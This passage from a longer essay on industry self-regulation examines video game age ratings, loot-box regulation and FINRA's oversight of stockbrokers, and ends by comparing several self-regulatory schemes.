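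Nintendo and Sega, the leading console makers, disagreed about violence in games. Nintendo had insisted on a version of *Mortal Kombat* without blood, and Sega's bloodier version outsold it. As in Hollywood before 1934, a company that showed restraint could lose sales. A Sega executive told the senators that violent games such as *Night Trap* were mainly for adults.

The *Video Game Rating Act of 1994*, which Kohl introduced in the U.S. Senate with Joseph Lieberman and Byron Dorgan that February, would have created a five-member federal commission to spend a year helping the industry develop voluntary ratings. The commission would have closed if it found the ratings adequate. Otherwise, it could have required game makers and shops to tell customers about violence and sex in games, but it could not have banned a game or stopped a shop from selling one to a child. It would have shut down by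 the end of 1996 in any case.

The bill also offered the industry an antitrust exemption so that competitors could agree on guidelines. The exemption did not cover boycotts, so publishers and shops still could not safely agree to shut out a company that refused to have its games rated. However, a shop could refuse unrated games on its own. At a hearing in March 1994, officials of Wal-Mart, Toys R Us and Babbage's promised to do so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Video Game Industry Vows to Develop Rating System* (1994).

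The industry announced its ratings on 29 July. Lieberman and Kohl had said they would withdraw the bill if game makers policed themselves, and Congress never passed it. A trade association representing Nintendo, Sega and other publishers set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) to run the system. The Los Angeles Times' *Video Game Makers Unveil Consumer Rating System* (1994) reports that the association had spent more than $1 million developing the ratings and that the board would fund itself by charging $500 per game.

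Makers of computer games announced a rival system the same day. Publishers would fill in a questionnaire and attest that their answers were honest, and no reviewer would look at the game. The ESRB's human review prevailed, but the board later adopted questionnaires for downloaded games.

### How the board rates a boxed game

A publisher answers questions about violence, sex, language, gambling and other content, and sends the ESRB a video of typical play and the most extreme scenes. At least three trained raters watch the video and recommend a rating. The board then confirms the rating, sometimes after comparing it with those of similar games. According to ESRB's *Ratings Process*, the publisher can accept the result or change the game and submit it again.

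The main categories are E (Everyone), E10+ (ages 10 and up), T (Teen, 13 and up), M (Mature, 17 and up), and AO (Adults Only, 18 and up). Although M and AO are only a year apart, big retailers sell M-rated games but few stock AO games, and console makers generally do not allow AO games on their machines.

The raters do not play the game, as two staff members explain in ESRB's *A Conversation with Bill and Rocco*. This is sensible, because a game may take 50 hours to finish and a player may never come across its worst scene. But it makes ESRB depend on the publisher's honesty far more than the film board does, since film raters watch the whole film. After a boxed game goes on sale, ESRB's testers usually play it for four or five hours.

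The raters have not had much time for each game either. Game Developer's *This Game Is Not Yet Rated*, an older account, describes six anonymous raters who rated up to 150 games a month before the Christmas season. With three raters per game, each would have reviewed up to about 75 games a month, or three or four every working day.

A publisher that conceals content risks a fine of up to $1 million. The maximum fine would hurt a small company, but a hit game can earn hundreds of millions of dollars. If the board had a one-in-ten chance of discovering a hidden scene, the maximum fine would cost the publisher an expected $100,000. The greater risk for a large publisher is that shops will stop selling the game.

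No federal law requires a game to have a rating, but publishers seek one so that stores will carry their games. Most major retailers have policies that require ratings, according to the ESRB, and CGMagazine's *How Regulation Keeps Video Gamers Safe* says Nintendo, PlayStation and Xbox generally require one before a game can appear in their online stores. Console makers can enforce this because they control which games run on their machines. They also had a strong motive to support ratings in 1994, since parents and senators blamed them for games that other companies had made.

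Shops lost few sales by refusing unrated games, because a rating was cheap and any publisher could get one. A shop could also tell an angry parent that the box had carried a warning. Shops had less reason to turn away a child with money, since that meant losing a sale. In July 1994 a Wal-Mart official said that asking every customer for proof of age would probably be "cumbersome".

### Hidden sex scenes in *Grand Theft Auto*

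In 2004 Take-Two, one of the largest American publishers, released *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* with an M rating. Its developers had disabled an interactive sex scene but left it in the game's code. In June 2005 a hobbyist published a small program called "Hot Coffee" that unlocked the scene. The developer first blamed hackers, but players found the same material on the console discs, which showed that the developer had put it there.

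The board investigated and changed the rating of *San Andreas* from M to AO in July. Large chains imposed most of the penalty by taking the game off their shelves, and Take-Two had to produce a version without the scene. This is better evidence of enforcement against an important member than anything in the public record of film ratings, because the game was one of the country's best sellers.

The board was much weaker at detecting undisclosed content. It learned of the scene from the public more than seven months after the game's release, when millions of people had already bought it. A few hours of play-testing could not have found a scene that no ordinary player could reach. Take-Two could also argue that it had not needed to mention content it had disabled, and the rules at the time did not clearly require it to.

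The board closed that gap by requiring publishers to disclose locked content if it could affect the rating. The ESRB says that in 2006 it raised its maximum fine to $1 million and set up a council with leading retailers to improve enforcement in shops. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought its own case, which Take-Two settled that year without paying a fine.

Hot Coffee also revived the threat of legislation. Game Developer describes a federal bill that would have penalised shops for selling M or AO games to minors, with a fine of $5,000 or 500 hours of service for each repeat offence. The bill would also have required the FTC to investigate whether the board was rating games properly. One publisher's lapse had put every retailer at risk of a fine, which gave shops a reason to be strict with the next publisher that lapsed.

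### What undercover teenagers could buy

After the Columbine shooting, the FTC sent undercover shoppers aged 13 to 16 to shops as well as cinemas. They went in without a parent and tried to buy products meant for older customers. In the first survey, in 2000, 84 per cent of those who tried to buy an M-rated game succeeded. The industry was "unpleasantly surprised", according to *FTC Survey* by the Entertainment Merchants Association, which represents retailers.

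The FTC published its last survey in 2013, based on teenagers' attempts to buy products between April and June 2012. The table shows the share of teenagers who were able to buy each product.

| Product | Earlier surveys | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-rated games | 84% (2000), 69% (2003), 42% (2005), 20% (2008) | 13% | 13% |
| Tickets to R-rated films | | About 33% | 24% |
| R-rated films on DVD | | 38% | 30% |
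| Unrated DVDs of R-rated films | | 47% | 30% |
| Music CDs with a warning label | 72% (2009) | 64% | 47% |

Sales of mature games to minors fell by 22 percentage points between the previous survey and the 2008 survey, which is too large a drop to be luck. The 2008 survey covered 253 shops, according to Game Developer's *FTC Survey Shows Kids Unable To Buy Mature Games*, and in a sample of that size, chance would normally move the result by about five points in either direction.

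Shops also enforced ratings more strictly for games than for other products. According to the FTC, in 2012 Target refused all 37 teenagers who tried to buy an M-rated game, but sold an R-rated DVD to 51 per cent of those who asked for one. Target may still have sold M-rated games to some teenagers, since a chain that sold to 8 per cent of them would have about a 5 per cent chance of refusing 37 in a row. But the contrast with DVDs suggests that Target had specific procedures for games, rather than being equally careful with all products.

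The board's retail council probably helped. Most large game retailers belonged to it, and its members submitted to audits by mystery shoppers twice a year, according to FTC (2009). These audits let head offices find branches that ignored company policy. Music shops had less to enforce, because the warning label on a CD does not set an age limit.

The surveys did not measure how many children played violent games or whether the board had given each game the right rating. A 14-year-old could get a game by asking a parent to buy it or by borrowing it from an older brother, and neither would appear in the figures.

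These figures may also understate how often shops as a whole sold M-rated games to teenagers. In 2005, according to the FTC, teenagers succeeded in buying them in 35 per cent of attempts at national chains but 63 per cent at regional or local sellers. The 2012 survey covered only national and regional chains. If independent shops were still much laxer, the rate for all shops was above the 13 per cent found in that survey, though the national chains had clearly improved.

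### After the Supreme Court ruled out sales bans

Much of the improvement came while legislators were threatening the industry. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Survey*, a 2006 Reuters report, many state and federal lawmakers wanted to ban the sale of violent or sexually explicit games to minors because they thought shops did too little to enforce the ratings.

California passed a law in 2005 banning the sale or rental of certain violent games to anyone under 18, with a fine of up to $1,000. The industry sued, and in June 2011 the Supreme Court struck the law down 7–2 in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*. California had relied on *Ginsberg*, the 1968 ruling that let states keep sexual material from minors. The Court refused to extend that ruling to violence because the country had no tradition of shielding children from violent stories. The majority cited the gore in Grimm's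 fairy tales as an example. The Court also found that research showed at best a correlation between violent games and aggression, and did not prove that the games caused it.

The ratings, which the industry had created to avoid legislation, helped it defeat California's law in court. The Court cited the FTC's 2009 report, in which shops had refused to sell M-rated games to minors 80 per cent of the time. It reasoned that the voluntary system already did much of what California wanted, and that closing the remaining "modest gap" was not important enough to justify restricting speech.

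*Brown* provides a rough test of whether shops had complied only because they feared legislation. Teenagers managed to buy M-rated games in 13 per cent of attempts both in 2010, before the ruling, and in spring 2012, about a year after it. Shops and cinemas became stricter about films and music over the same two years.

A year is a short time, however, and a chain that has trained its staff and programmed its tills to ask for a date of birth has little reason to undo that work immediately. The threat had also been weakening for years before 2011, because lower courts had repeatedly struck down state and local bans. Sales to minors fell throughout that period, so shops must have had other motives too, such as avoiding parents' anger or a poor showing in the results the FTC published for each chain.

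The FTC does not appear to have repeated the survey since 2012, so there is no outside evidence on whether compliance has lasted. The nearest substitute is mystery shopping by the industry's own retail council.

### Ratings for downloaded games

Even a new survey of shops would be less informative than the old ones, because many players now download their games. PlayStation plans to phase out physical games by January 2028, according to VGC's *PlayStation beats $2.6 billion lawsuit over its game prices*. An online store has no assistant who can look at a customer and ask for identification, and relies mostly on the age given for an account and on parents switching on the controls. The FTC could test these safeguards by having teenagers open accounts and try to buy M-rated games.

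The board has also stopped reviewing most downloaded games before release. Developers of games with no boxed version fill in an online questionnaire from the International Age Rating Coalition, a system that rating bodies in several countries share, and software assigns a rating from the answers. Human reviewers would struggle with the volume. In 1994 the industry expected to release about 2,500 titles a year, and app stores now receive far more.

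The board checks some of these ratings afterwards. When it first moved downloaded games to questionnaires, a spokesman told Digital Trends that it would test every game within 24 to 48 hours of release (*ESRB switches to computer automated process for online game ratings*). In its current description of the process, the board says that it monitors ratings and tests products after release, but it does not commit to testing every game or to a deadline.

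The board argues that it can correct a wrong rating online almost at once, unlike a label printed on a million boxes. Quick correction does limit the damage, but the board describes its fines as a tool for boxed games, so a developer that understates the content of a downloaded game may lose only the false rating. *F* in the earlier formula is then close to zero, and a careless or dishonest developer has little reason not to try for a lower rating.

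### Loot boxes

A loot box is a virtual container that a player pays to open without knowing what is inside. It may hold a rare character or weapon, but usually holds something common. The board has dealt with loot boxes mainly through disclosure, and since 2020 has labeled games that sell them "In-Game Purchases (Includes Random Items)." The label does not change a game's age category or show parents what a prize is likely to cost.

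*Genshin Impact*, a popular game rated Teen, shows how much a parent might need to know. Players buy virtual currency and exchange it for loot boxes, which give them a chance to win a character. In January 2025 the FTC accused the game's maker, Cognosphere, of misleading players about the odds and the real cost, marketing loot boxes unfairly to children, and breaking a children's privacy law. According to an agency statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Video Game Maker Paying $20 Million in FTC Kid-Privacy Case* (2025), players had spent hundreds of dollars on prizes they stood little chance of winning.

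Cognosphere settled for $20 million, 20 times the board's largest fine. ESRB's *A Kids Privacy Adventure* sets out the other terms. The company may not sell loot boxes to children under 16 without a parent's consent. If it sells them for virtual currency, it must also let players pay directly in real money, so that they can see the price. The settlement binds only Cognosphere. *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025) dissents from part of it, and Ferguson became the agency's chairman a few days later.

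American law has changed little since. As of March 2026, no federal or state statute expressly classed loot boxes as gambling, according to *How Does US Consumer Protection Law Apply to Video Game Loot Boxes* (Hoppe, 2026). Private lawsuits have mostly failed, partly because courts doubted that a virtual item counts as a "thing of value".

New York's attorney general is trying to overcome that objection in a suit she filed in February 2026 against Valve, which makes *Counter-Strike* and runs the online store Steam. Players pay $2.49 for a key to open a case. One case gives about a 0.26 per cent chance of getting an item of the rarest kind, according to Mondaq's *New York Targets Valve's Loot Boxes As Illegal Gambling*, so a player would need 385 keys on average, costing about $960. The state argues that the prizes plainly have value, since players can resell them and one reportedly sold for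 more than $1 million. In a separate lawsuit in Washington State, Valve has asked a federal court to dismiss the claims, comparing its boxes to packs of baseball cards, according to Mondaq's *Loot Box Litigation Intensifies As Valve Fights Gambling Claims*.

Loot boxes are a harder problem for the board than violence was, because the companies it relies on to keep games off the market now profit from them. A shop lost almost nothing by refusing unrated games in 1994, but a console maker or app store that refused games with loot boxes would lose its share of what players spend on them. Valve is an extreme example, since it makes the games, sells the keys to the boxes, runs a marketplace for the prizes and takes a fee on each resale.

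European ratings have become stricter. In June 2026 PEGI, the industry's rating system for most of Europe, began giving new games with paid random items a default rating of 16. In October it began applying the rule to existing games, including *Pokémon Go* and the football series *EA Sports FC*, according to VGC's *EA Sports FC and Pokémon Go age ratings bumped to 16*. The American board has rated recent *EA Sports FC* games suitable for everyone.

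PEGI said it wanted to match the German ratings body, which had already made similar changes in 2023 after Germany revised its youth protection law. As late as 2024, the head of PEGI's British administrator was reluctant to put games with loot boxes in the same age band as violent ones, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Games with loot boxes receive updated PEGI 16 rating*.

Britain has tested voluntary measures more directly. The industry issued guidance on loot boxes in July 2023, and the government commissioned researchers to evaluate it, who surveyed nearly 2,500 children and more than 2,300 parents. Forty-five per cent of the children had spent money on loot boxes, and a third of the parents lacked a basic understanding of them. DCMS's *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections*, published on 4 December 2026, concludes that the industry's protections "have not been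 fully effective". The government still chose another voluntary plan, with better age checks, clearer information and a duty to report on progress. The survey took place too early to show much about PEGI's new ratings.

The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act of 11 November 2026 would go further. It would require companies to disclose the odds and let any player switch loot boxes off. It would also bar companies from offering them to anyone under 18 if the game is aimed at minors or the company is reasonably certain that minors play it. Parents could not waive the ban. WH Partners' *The Proposed Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that a PEGI rating below 18 could serve as evidence that a game is meant for minors. A publisher that wanted to keep its loot boxes would therefore have a reason to seek an 18 rating. The proposal still needs the approval of the European Parliament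 and the member states.

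## FINRA: self-regulation of stockbrokers under federal law

US federal law requires nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), whereas console makers can choose whether to insist on ratings for the games they sell. FINRA is a private, non-profit company that writes rules for its members, inspects and fines them, and can put them out of business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for the securities markets, supervises FINRA.

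### How a private association came to hold public power

Stock exchanges had long disciplined their own members, but no comparable body oversaw the many dealers who traded shares off the exchanges. The Maloney Act of 1938 allowed these dealers to form associations and register them with the SEC. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered the next year.

Dealers did not have to join the NASD, but staying out was expensive. The Act let the NASD forbid its members to give outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another, so an outsider had to trade on the same terms as the public. Some firms still stayed out, and the SEC regulated them directly from the 1960s until 1983, when Congress made them join.

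The SEC's power over the NASD grew too. William Douglas, who chaired the SEC in 1938, compared the government's role to keeping a shotgun behind the door. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, says the SEC later moved from that role to "standing in the room". According to Cato, Congress widened the SEC's authority in 1975 because of gaps in the private bodies' performance, and more of those bodies' rules and disciplinary actions then needed federal approval or review. In 2007 the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

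### What FINRA does to its members

FINRA had 3,184 member firms at the end of 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates*. During the year, 163 firms left and 98 joined. These firms employed 639,723 registered representatives, the people licensed to sell securities, by FINRA's count. Industry fees pay for a budget of about $1.3 billion, according to the legal publication Lawfare. FINRA has roughly twelve times INPO's budget and about 145 times as many members.

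Public members of FINRA's board must outnumber those from the industry. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reports a worry about "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest change and the board loses sight of the public. FINRA must also submit its rule changes to the SEC, which invites comments and has to approve most changes before they take effect.

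FINRA examines every firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often, which implies at least 800 routine examinations a year. FINRA's *Key Statistics* does not give the actual number, but it reports that staff reviewed 75,125 advertisements and sales communications in 2024. The examiners are FINRA employees, whereas some of INPO's are on loan from other firms. Peers take part later, when a professional hearing officer and two people from the industry decide a contested case. A firm that loses can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

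| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New disciplinary actions | 808 | 782 | 743 | 610 | 730 |
| Fines and surrendered profits | $60.7m | $97.9m | $64.4m | $103.2m | $75.6m |
| Repayments to customers | $25.2m | $47.0m | $26.2m | $7.5m | $24.0m |
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| People barred from the industry | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 |

FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. The report says that FINRA's operating budget assumes no income from fines and that staff pay does not depend on them. This removes one temptation to fine firms to raise money, although the board can still spend the fines on approved projects such as new technology and training.

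The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 FINRA cases in 2025, down from 552 the year before, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). FINRA's own figure for 2024 is higher, probably because it includes minor violations and cases that FINRA handles for stock exchanges. A $26 million fine against the brokerage Robinhood made up about a third of the total fined in 2025.

Brian Rubin, one of the lawyers who did the count, offered several explanations in InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*, including a strong stock market, fewer firms and representatives, and FINRA's willingness to settle problems informally. But the number of representatives has risen by 5 per cent since 2021, so that part looks doubtful. A strong market could reduce cases without making brokers more honest, since customers who are making money complain less.

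### Law in place of shared fate

Misconduct by one broker harms other brokers much less than an accident at one reactor harms other reactor owners. When one firm cheats its customers, a few investors may lose faith in brokers generally, but most will blame the firm and some will move their accounts to a rival.

In the earlier example of ten firms, a cheat saved $3 million and bore $1 million of the damage it caused. With 3,184 equal firms, it would bear only about $3,000 and keep almost the whole $3 million. If inspectors caught one cheat in four, the penalty needed to deter cheating would rise from $8 million to nearly $12 million. Each honest firm would also lose only about $3,000, so none would think it worth paying for inspectors.

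Federal law avoids both problems. Every firm must pay for the inspectors, whether or not it thinks they are useful, and an expelled firm loses the right to deal with the public. Congress also created a modest form of shared fate in 1970, when it set up a fund, paid for by brokerages, to repay customers if a brokerage fails with their money or shares missing. After the failures of 2008, the fund raised each firm's contribution from a flat $150 a year to 0.25 per cent of net operating revenue. A firm with revenue of $10 million therefore pays $25,000, which is probably too little to make its managers take an interest in how competitors treat their clients.

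FINRA rarely uses its strongest penalty, expulsion. It expelled 19 firms in the five years to 2024, about four a year. In June 2026 it expelled a New York brokerage over claims that the founders had harmed customers by trading excessively in their accounts, earning the firm millions in revenue (Perera, 2026, *FINRA Expels NY Firm, Bars Founders Over Churning Scheme*). FINRA has never expelled a firm the size of Merrill Lynch, and doing so would disrupt millions of accounts. The biggest firms, like INPO's members, therefore face an ultimate penalty that is hard to believe in.

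FINRA does fine large firms. It fined Robinhood $57 million in 2021, the largest fine in its history, though a second fine four years later suggests that the first did not fix every problem. Small firms complain that they bear too much of the burden. InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* covered a law firm's analysis that made this case. FINRA denied that formal actions against small firms had risen by 90 per cent between 2020 and 2025, but it acknowledged "a far more modest increase".

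### The dealers who avoided odd eighths

The NASD regulated dealers and, in the 1970s, also set up Nasdaq, the electronic market where many of them traded, according to a FINRA history of its technology. It therefore had to police the firms whose business its own market depended on.

Nasdaq dealers made money on the spread, the gap between their buying price for a share and their higher selling price. They quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, so the narrowest normal spread should have been 12.5 cents. Two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, looked at 100 of the most actively traded Nasdaq shares in 1991. For 70 of them, dealers almost never used odd eighths such as 1/8 or 3/8, which kept the spread at 25 cents or more. A customer who bought and then sold 1,000 shares at the quoted prices lost at least $250 to the spread, when $125 might have been enough.

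Newspapers reported the finding in May 1994. Dealers in several leading shares, including Microsoft and Intel, began to use odd eighths almost at once, and the spreads fell by nearly half. The wider spreads therefore had not reflected the real cost of trading, which press coverage would not have changed.

After its own investigation, the SEC reported in August 1996 that dealers had followed a common pricing convention and harassed firms that offered better prices. The NASD had received information about the convention by 1990 but had not investigated it properly. The SEC also concluded that dealers had too much influence over the NASD's rules and discipline. The NASD neither admitted nor denied the findings, but it agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement. It reorganised to separate regulation from the running of Nasdaq, gave the public a larger role in its governance,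 and later sold Nasdaq.

Shared fate gave the dealers no reason to stop this kind of misconduct, because wide spreads hurt customers but helped every dealer that went along with them. Dealers who knew about the practice therefore had good reason to keep quiet. The SEC had the legal power to intervene throughout, but it acted only after two academics had published the evidence.

### Madoff and Stanford

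FINRA's predecessor and then FINRA regularly examined the brokerage owned by Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq. Madoff was running the largest known Ponzi scheme, using new investors' money to pay earlier ones. When it collapsed in December 2008, his customers' statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist. Two months later the SEC accused Allen Stanford, a Texan financier, of a fraud involving about $7 billion in certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua. A FINRA member that Stanford owned had sold the certificates to Americans.

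A special committee of FINRA's board reported on both cases in September 2009. Madoff ran the fraud through his investment advisory business, and FINRA has authority over brokers but not over investment advisers. The committee still said examiners had come across facts at the brokerage that, in hindsight, they should have pursued.

The committee was harder on FINRA over Stanford. Between 2003 and 2005, staff received credible information from at least five sources that the certificates might be fraudulent. One problem was legal doubt about whether a foreign bank's certificates counted as securities and so fell under FINRA's rules, but examiners could have asked more questions without settling that point first.

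Government inspectors did no better with Madoff. The SEC's inspector general found that the agency had received six substantive complaints about him since 1992 and had never investigated him competently. The two frauds are therefore poor evidence that a public agency would have done FINRA's job well. They show that both government and industry inspectors can visit a firm repeatedly and miss a fraud if they stop at the limits of their authority or their checklist.

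FINRA set up a fraud detection office after the report. Congress did not give FINRA authority over investment advisers, and the SEC examines only about 15 per cent of them each year, or each adviser once every six or seven years on average. Brokers can expect a FINRA examination at least every four years.

### How many advisers have a record

FINRA publishes the disciplinary history of every registered broker on a website called BrokerCheck. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) uses these records to follow about 1.2 million people registered between 2005 and 2015, including those who left the industry. It counts someone as having committed misconduct if the record shows, for example, a regulator's penalty, a settled customer complaint, or a firing after an allegation.

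About 7 per cent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share was above 15 per cent. Around a third of offenders had offended more than once. Offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, so checking a candidate's history would help a firm judge that risk.

Many firms did act on misconduct. About 48 per cent of offenders left their firm within a year, compared with 19 per cent of other advisers. But 44 per cent of the offenders who left found a job at another firm in the industry within a year, so roughly 73 per cent of all offenders were still in the business a year later. The firms that hired them tended to already employ more people with misconduct records.

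Some of the advisers may have done nothing wrong, because a firm will sometimes settle a weak complaint to save legal fees. The records probably miss real misconduct at least as often, since many customers never notice that an adviser has sold them a bad product, and brokers have been able to get complaints erased. The study also has no comparison group under a different kind of regulator, so it can't show whether the SEC alone would have kept more offenders out.

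The study does show where FINRA was weak. FINRA published the evidence it collected on a public website but left most decisions about offenders to employers, some of whom tolerated misconduct. A firm that sacked a dishonest adviser lost the business he brought in, and a less careful competitor could pick it up. Since 2022 FINRA has been able to make firms with unusually many past offences set money aside, which raises the cost of hiring offenders. The study's data end too early to show whether this works.

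### Alpine's challenge

Compulsory membership makes FINRA strong, but it also raises a constitutional question. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't give government power to a private body unless a government agency supervises how it uses that power. FINRA's critics say the SEC supervises too little. They add that if FINRA is part of the government, it has to follow rules it now escapes, including those for appointing government officers.

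A broker questioned by the SEC can invoke the constitutional right against self-incrimination. Courts have generally treated FINRA as a private body to which that right does not apply, so FINRA can bar a broker for refusing to answer. In May 2026 the SEC held that FINRA can keep demanding testimony after warning someone that charges are likely, according to Soto and Bustillo (2026), in *How Wells Notice Ruling Signals Future Of SEC Enforcement*.

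The leading case involved Alpine Securities, a brokerage that dealt in very cheap shares. FINRA accused it of charging customers $5,000 a month to keep an account and of taking their securities without permission. A hearing panel put the harm at $54.5 million and ordered Alpine's expulsion (Anderson, 2024, *FINRA Likely To Amend Expulsion Practices In Wake Of D.C. Circuit Ruling*). While Alpine was appealing, FINRA accused it of disobeying an order to stop and began a faster proceeding to expel it. Alpine asked a federal court to halt that proceeding.

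In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington gave Alpine part of what it wanted. All three judges agreed that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, as Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains. An expelled brokerage has to stop trading and may have no business left by the time the SEC hears its appeal, which would in effect make FINRA's decision final.

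Two of the judges went no further and let the proceeding itself continue. *DC Circuit Review*, a column on the law review blog Notice & Comment, describes the ruling as narrow, avoiding the larger issues. The third judge, Justin Walker, would have stopped FINRA from using its enforcement powers against Alpine altogether. FINRA and the federal government then urged the Supreme Court not to take the case. The Court declined to hear it on 2 June 2025, according to its docket for *Alpine Securities Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2025). Such a refusal does not mean that the justices agreed with the ruling.

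The ruling protects firms from an unreviewed expulsion, but review can be slow. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA's Illegal 'Private' Enforcement Regime* (2026) describes the case of Frank Black, a North Carolina broker. FINRA took four years to investigate and penalise him, the SEC took four more to decide his appeal, and a partial rehearing added another two. The Alliance is campaigning against FINRA, so it chose a bad case. But even if the SEC took only a year to review an expulsion, a firm that was taking its customers' shares might continue to do so during the review unless someone obtained an emergency order.

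Other challengers want more than a review before expulsion. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people the SEC accuses of fraud have a right to a jury before they have to pay civil penalties. If courts decided that FINRA was part of the government, its fines might be open to the same objection. One such challenge failed in July 2026, when a federal appeals court declined to rehear it (Bantz 2026, *6th Circ. Won't Rehear Mark Cuban-Backed FINRA Challenge*). In October another broker asked the Supreme Court to consider FINRA's power to impose fines in-house (Corso 2026, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*).

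A broad ruling against FINRA could reach well beyond brokers. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Exploring the Dynamics of Regulatory Adjudication* lists similar bodies that discipline auditors, futures traders and people in horse racing. INPO would be less exposed, since no law requires a utility to join it and it can't fine anyone. The Alpine ruling suggests that a private body can have the power to impose severe penalties if a government agency reviews them before they do irreversible damage. The agency then needs enough staff and expertise to review them quickly, which reduces the savings that made a private body attractive.

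### The case for FINRA and Steele's objection

The practical argument for a body like FINRA is that it can charge the industry for its costs and pay staff market wages, without the limits on government salaries, as *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* points out. In response to the fear that the industry will capture its own regulator, the article argues that companies already influence public agencies through private lobbying, and that a supervised private body would give the government and outsiders a formal place in the process. The point about public agencies is fair, but a company with a seat on the board can still lobby, and the Nasdaq dealers got their way for years inside a formal process that the SEC supervised.

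The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry funding with the way banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their products before the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is a little unfair to FINRA. The agencies had a reason to be generous because a bank that disliked one agency's rating could take its business to another, whereas brokers cannot leave FINRA for a competing regulator.

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...* (2026), Steele, a former assistant secretary of the Treasury, responds to proposals for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA. He argues from the history of finance that a self-regulatory organisation can play a narrow part in a system of regulation but can never be the whole of it. He also warns against a system that favours a few established companies and their investors and harms the public.

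The 2008 crisis supports him on the first point. The brokerages owned by Lehman Brothers and the other big investment banks belonged to FINRA, but the SEC supervised the parent companies only through a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme that September, saying the crisis had made it clear that "voluntary regulation does not work". FINRA could punish Lehman's brokers for misleading a customer, but it had no authority over how much the parent company borrowed.

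## What the successful cases have in common

Self-regulation can work without a small membership or a strong shared fate. INPO has 22 members, and an accident at any member's plant could damage all the other members. FINRA has more than 3,000, and most of them lose almost nothing when one cheats a customer, yet it has also inspected and disciplined its members for decades.

The table below compares them with five other schemes and with Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme with a poor record. It leaves out the Commercial Aviation Safety Team because the FAA is a member.

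| Scheme | Shared fate | Inspection | Regulator backing | Members | Sanction that bites | Evidence of good results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Strong | Staff and peers, about every two years | Strong: the NRC can close a plant | 22 | Poor grade, higher premium, NRC shutdown | Moderate: large gains, but the NRC shares the credit |
| WANO | Strong | Peers, every six years before Fukushima, moving to four | Varies by country | 120 (2012) | Almost none | Weak |
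| Center for Offshore Safety | Moderate | Audit firms that it accredits | Moderate: law requires audits but not membership | 18 (2021) | Federal order to stop work, mostly over paperwork | Weak |
| Airline audit | Weak | Auditors, every two years | Moderate: regulators use the results | 449 airlines on the registry | Loss of IATA membership and partners' business | Weak: selection may explain much of the gap |
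| Film ratings | Moderate | Parents watch each film before release | Threat of age-limit laws, now faint | A few big studios; others submit films by choice | Cinemas turn customers away | Moderate for ticket sales, weak for the ratings |
| Video game ratings | Moderate | Raters watch publishers' footage; questionnaires for downloads | Threat of sales bans until 2011 | Many publishers, few console makers | Shops and console makers refuse the game | Strong for shops up to 2012, none since |
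| FINRA | Weak | Its own staff, at least every four years | Strong: federal law compels membership | 3,184 (2025) | Fines, loss of the right to trade | Mixed: good records, no comparison group |
| Responsible Care | Strong | Self-assessment, then peers (1996), then outside auditors (2005) | Weak | About 180 (2000) | Almost none | Weak: several comparisons with non-members, mostly unfavourable |

Few of these schemes clearly pass all three tests for whether they held up. The video game board comes closest, at least for boxed games. INPO needed the NRC to close Peach Bottom, and FINRA's results are mixed. There is no clear case of the film board or the airline audit punishing one of its largest members.

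Eight cases are too few to separate the effects of six conditions. Schemes that last also attract more study than schemes that collapse, and reactor shutdowns and sales of violent games can't be measured on one scale. The table is therefore more useful for ruling conditions out than for proving that they matter. One success without a condition shows that it isn't essential, and one failure with it shows that it isn't enough.

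### An outside check and an outside penalty

In all five schemes with some success, someone outside the firm checks its work, and someone other than its fellow members can make it lose business. Cinemas, shops, airline partners and the NRC have that power, and Congress gave it to FINRA. WANO and Responsible Care had nobody comparable. The offshore regulator could stop a company from drilling, but it mostly used that power when documents were missing, and a severe penalty does little for safety unless it depends on what the inspectors find.

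King reached a similar view in his article for the Tuck School of Business. He put direct sanctions first and impartial checks second, and added a forum where members can revise the rules. His list isn't independent confirmation, because he knew the nuclear and chemical cases well. The forum looks helpful rather than essential, since the film board kept its role even though its standards drifted.

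Government also played a part in all five cases, ranging from writing a statute to holding a hearing. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) helps to show which kind of government pressure matters. Short and Toffel studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see which ones followed through on a commitment to police themselves. Plants did so more often when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less often when they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions.

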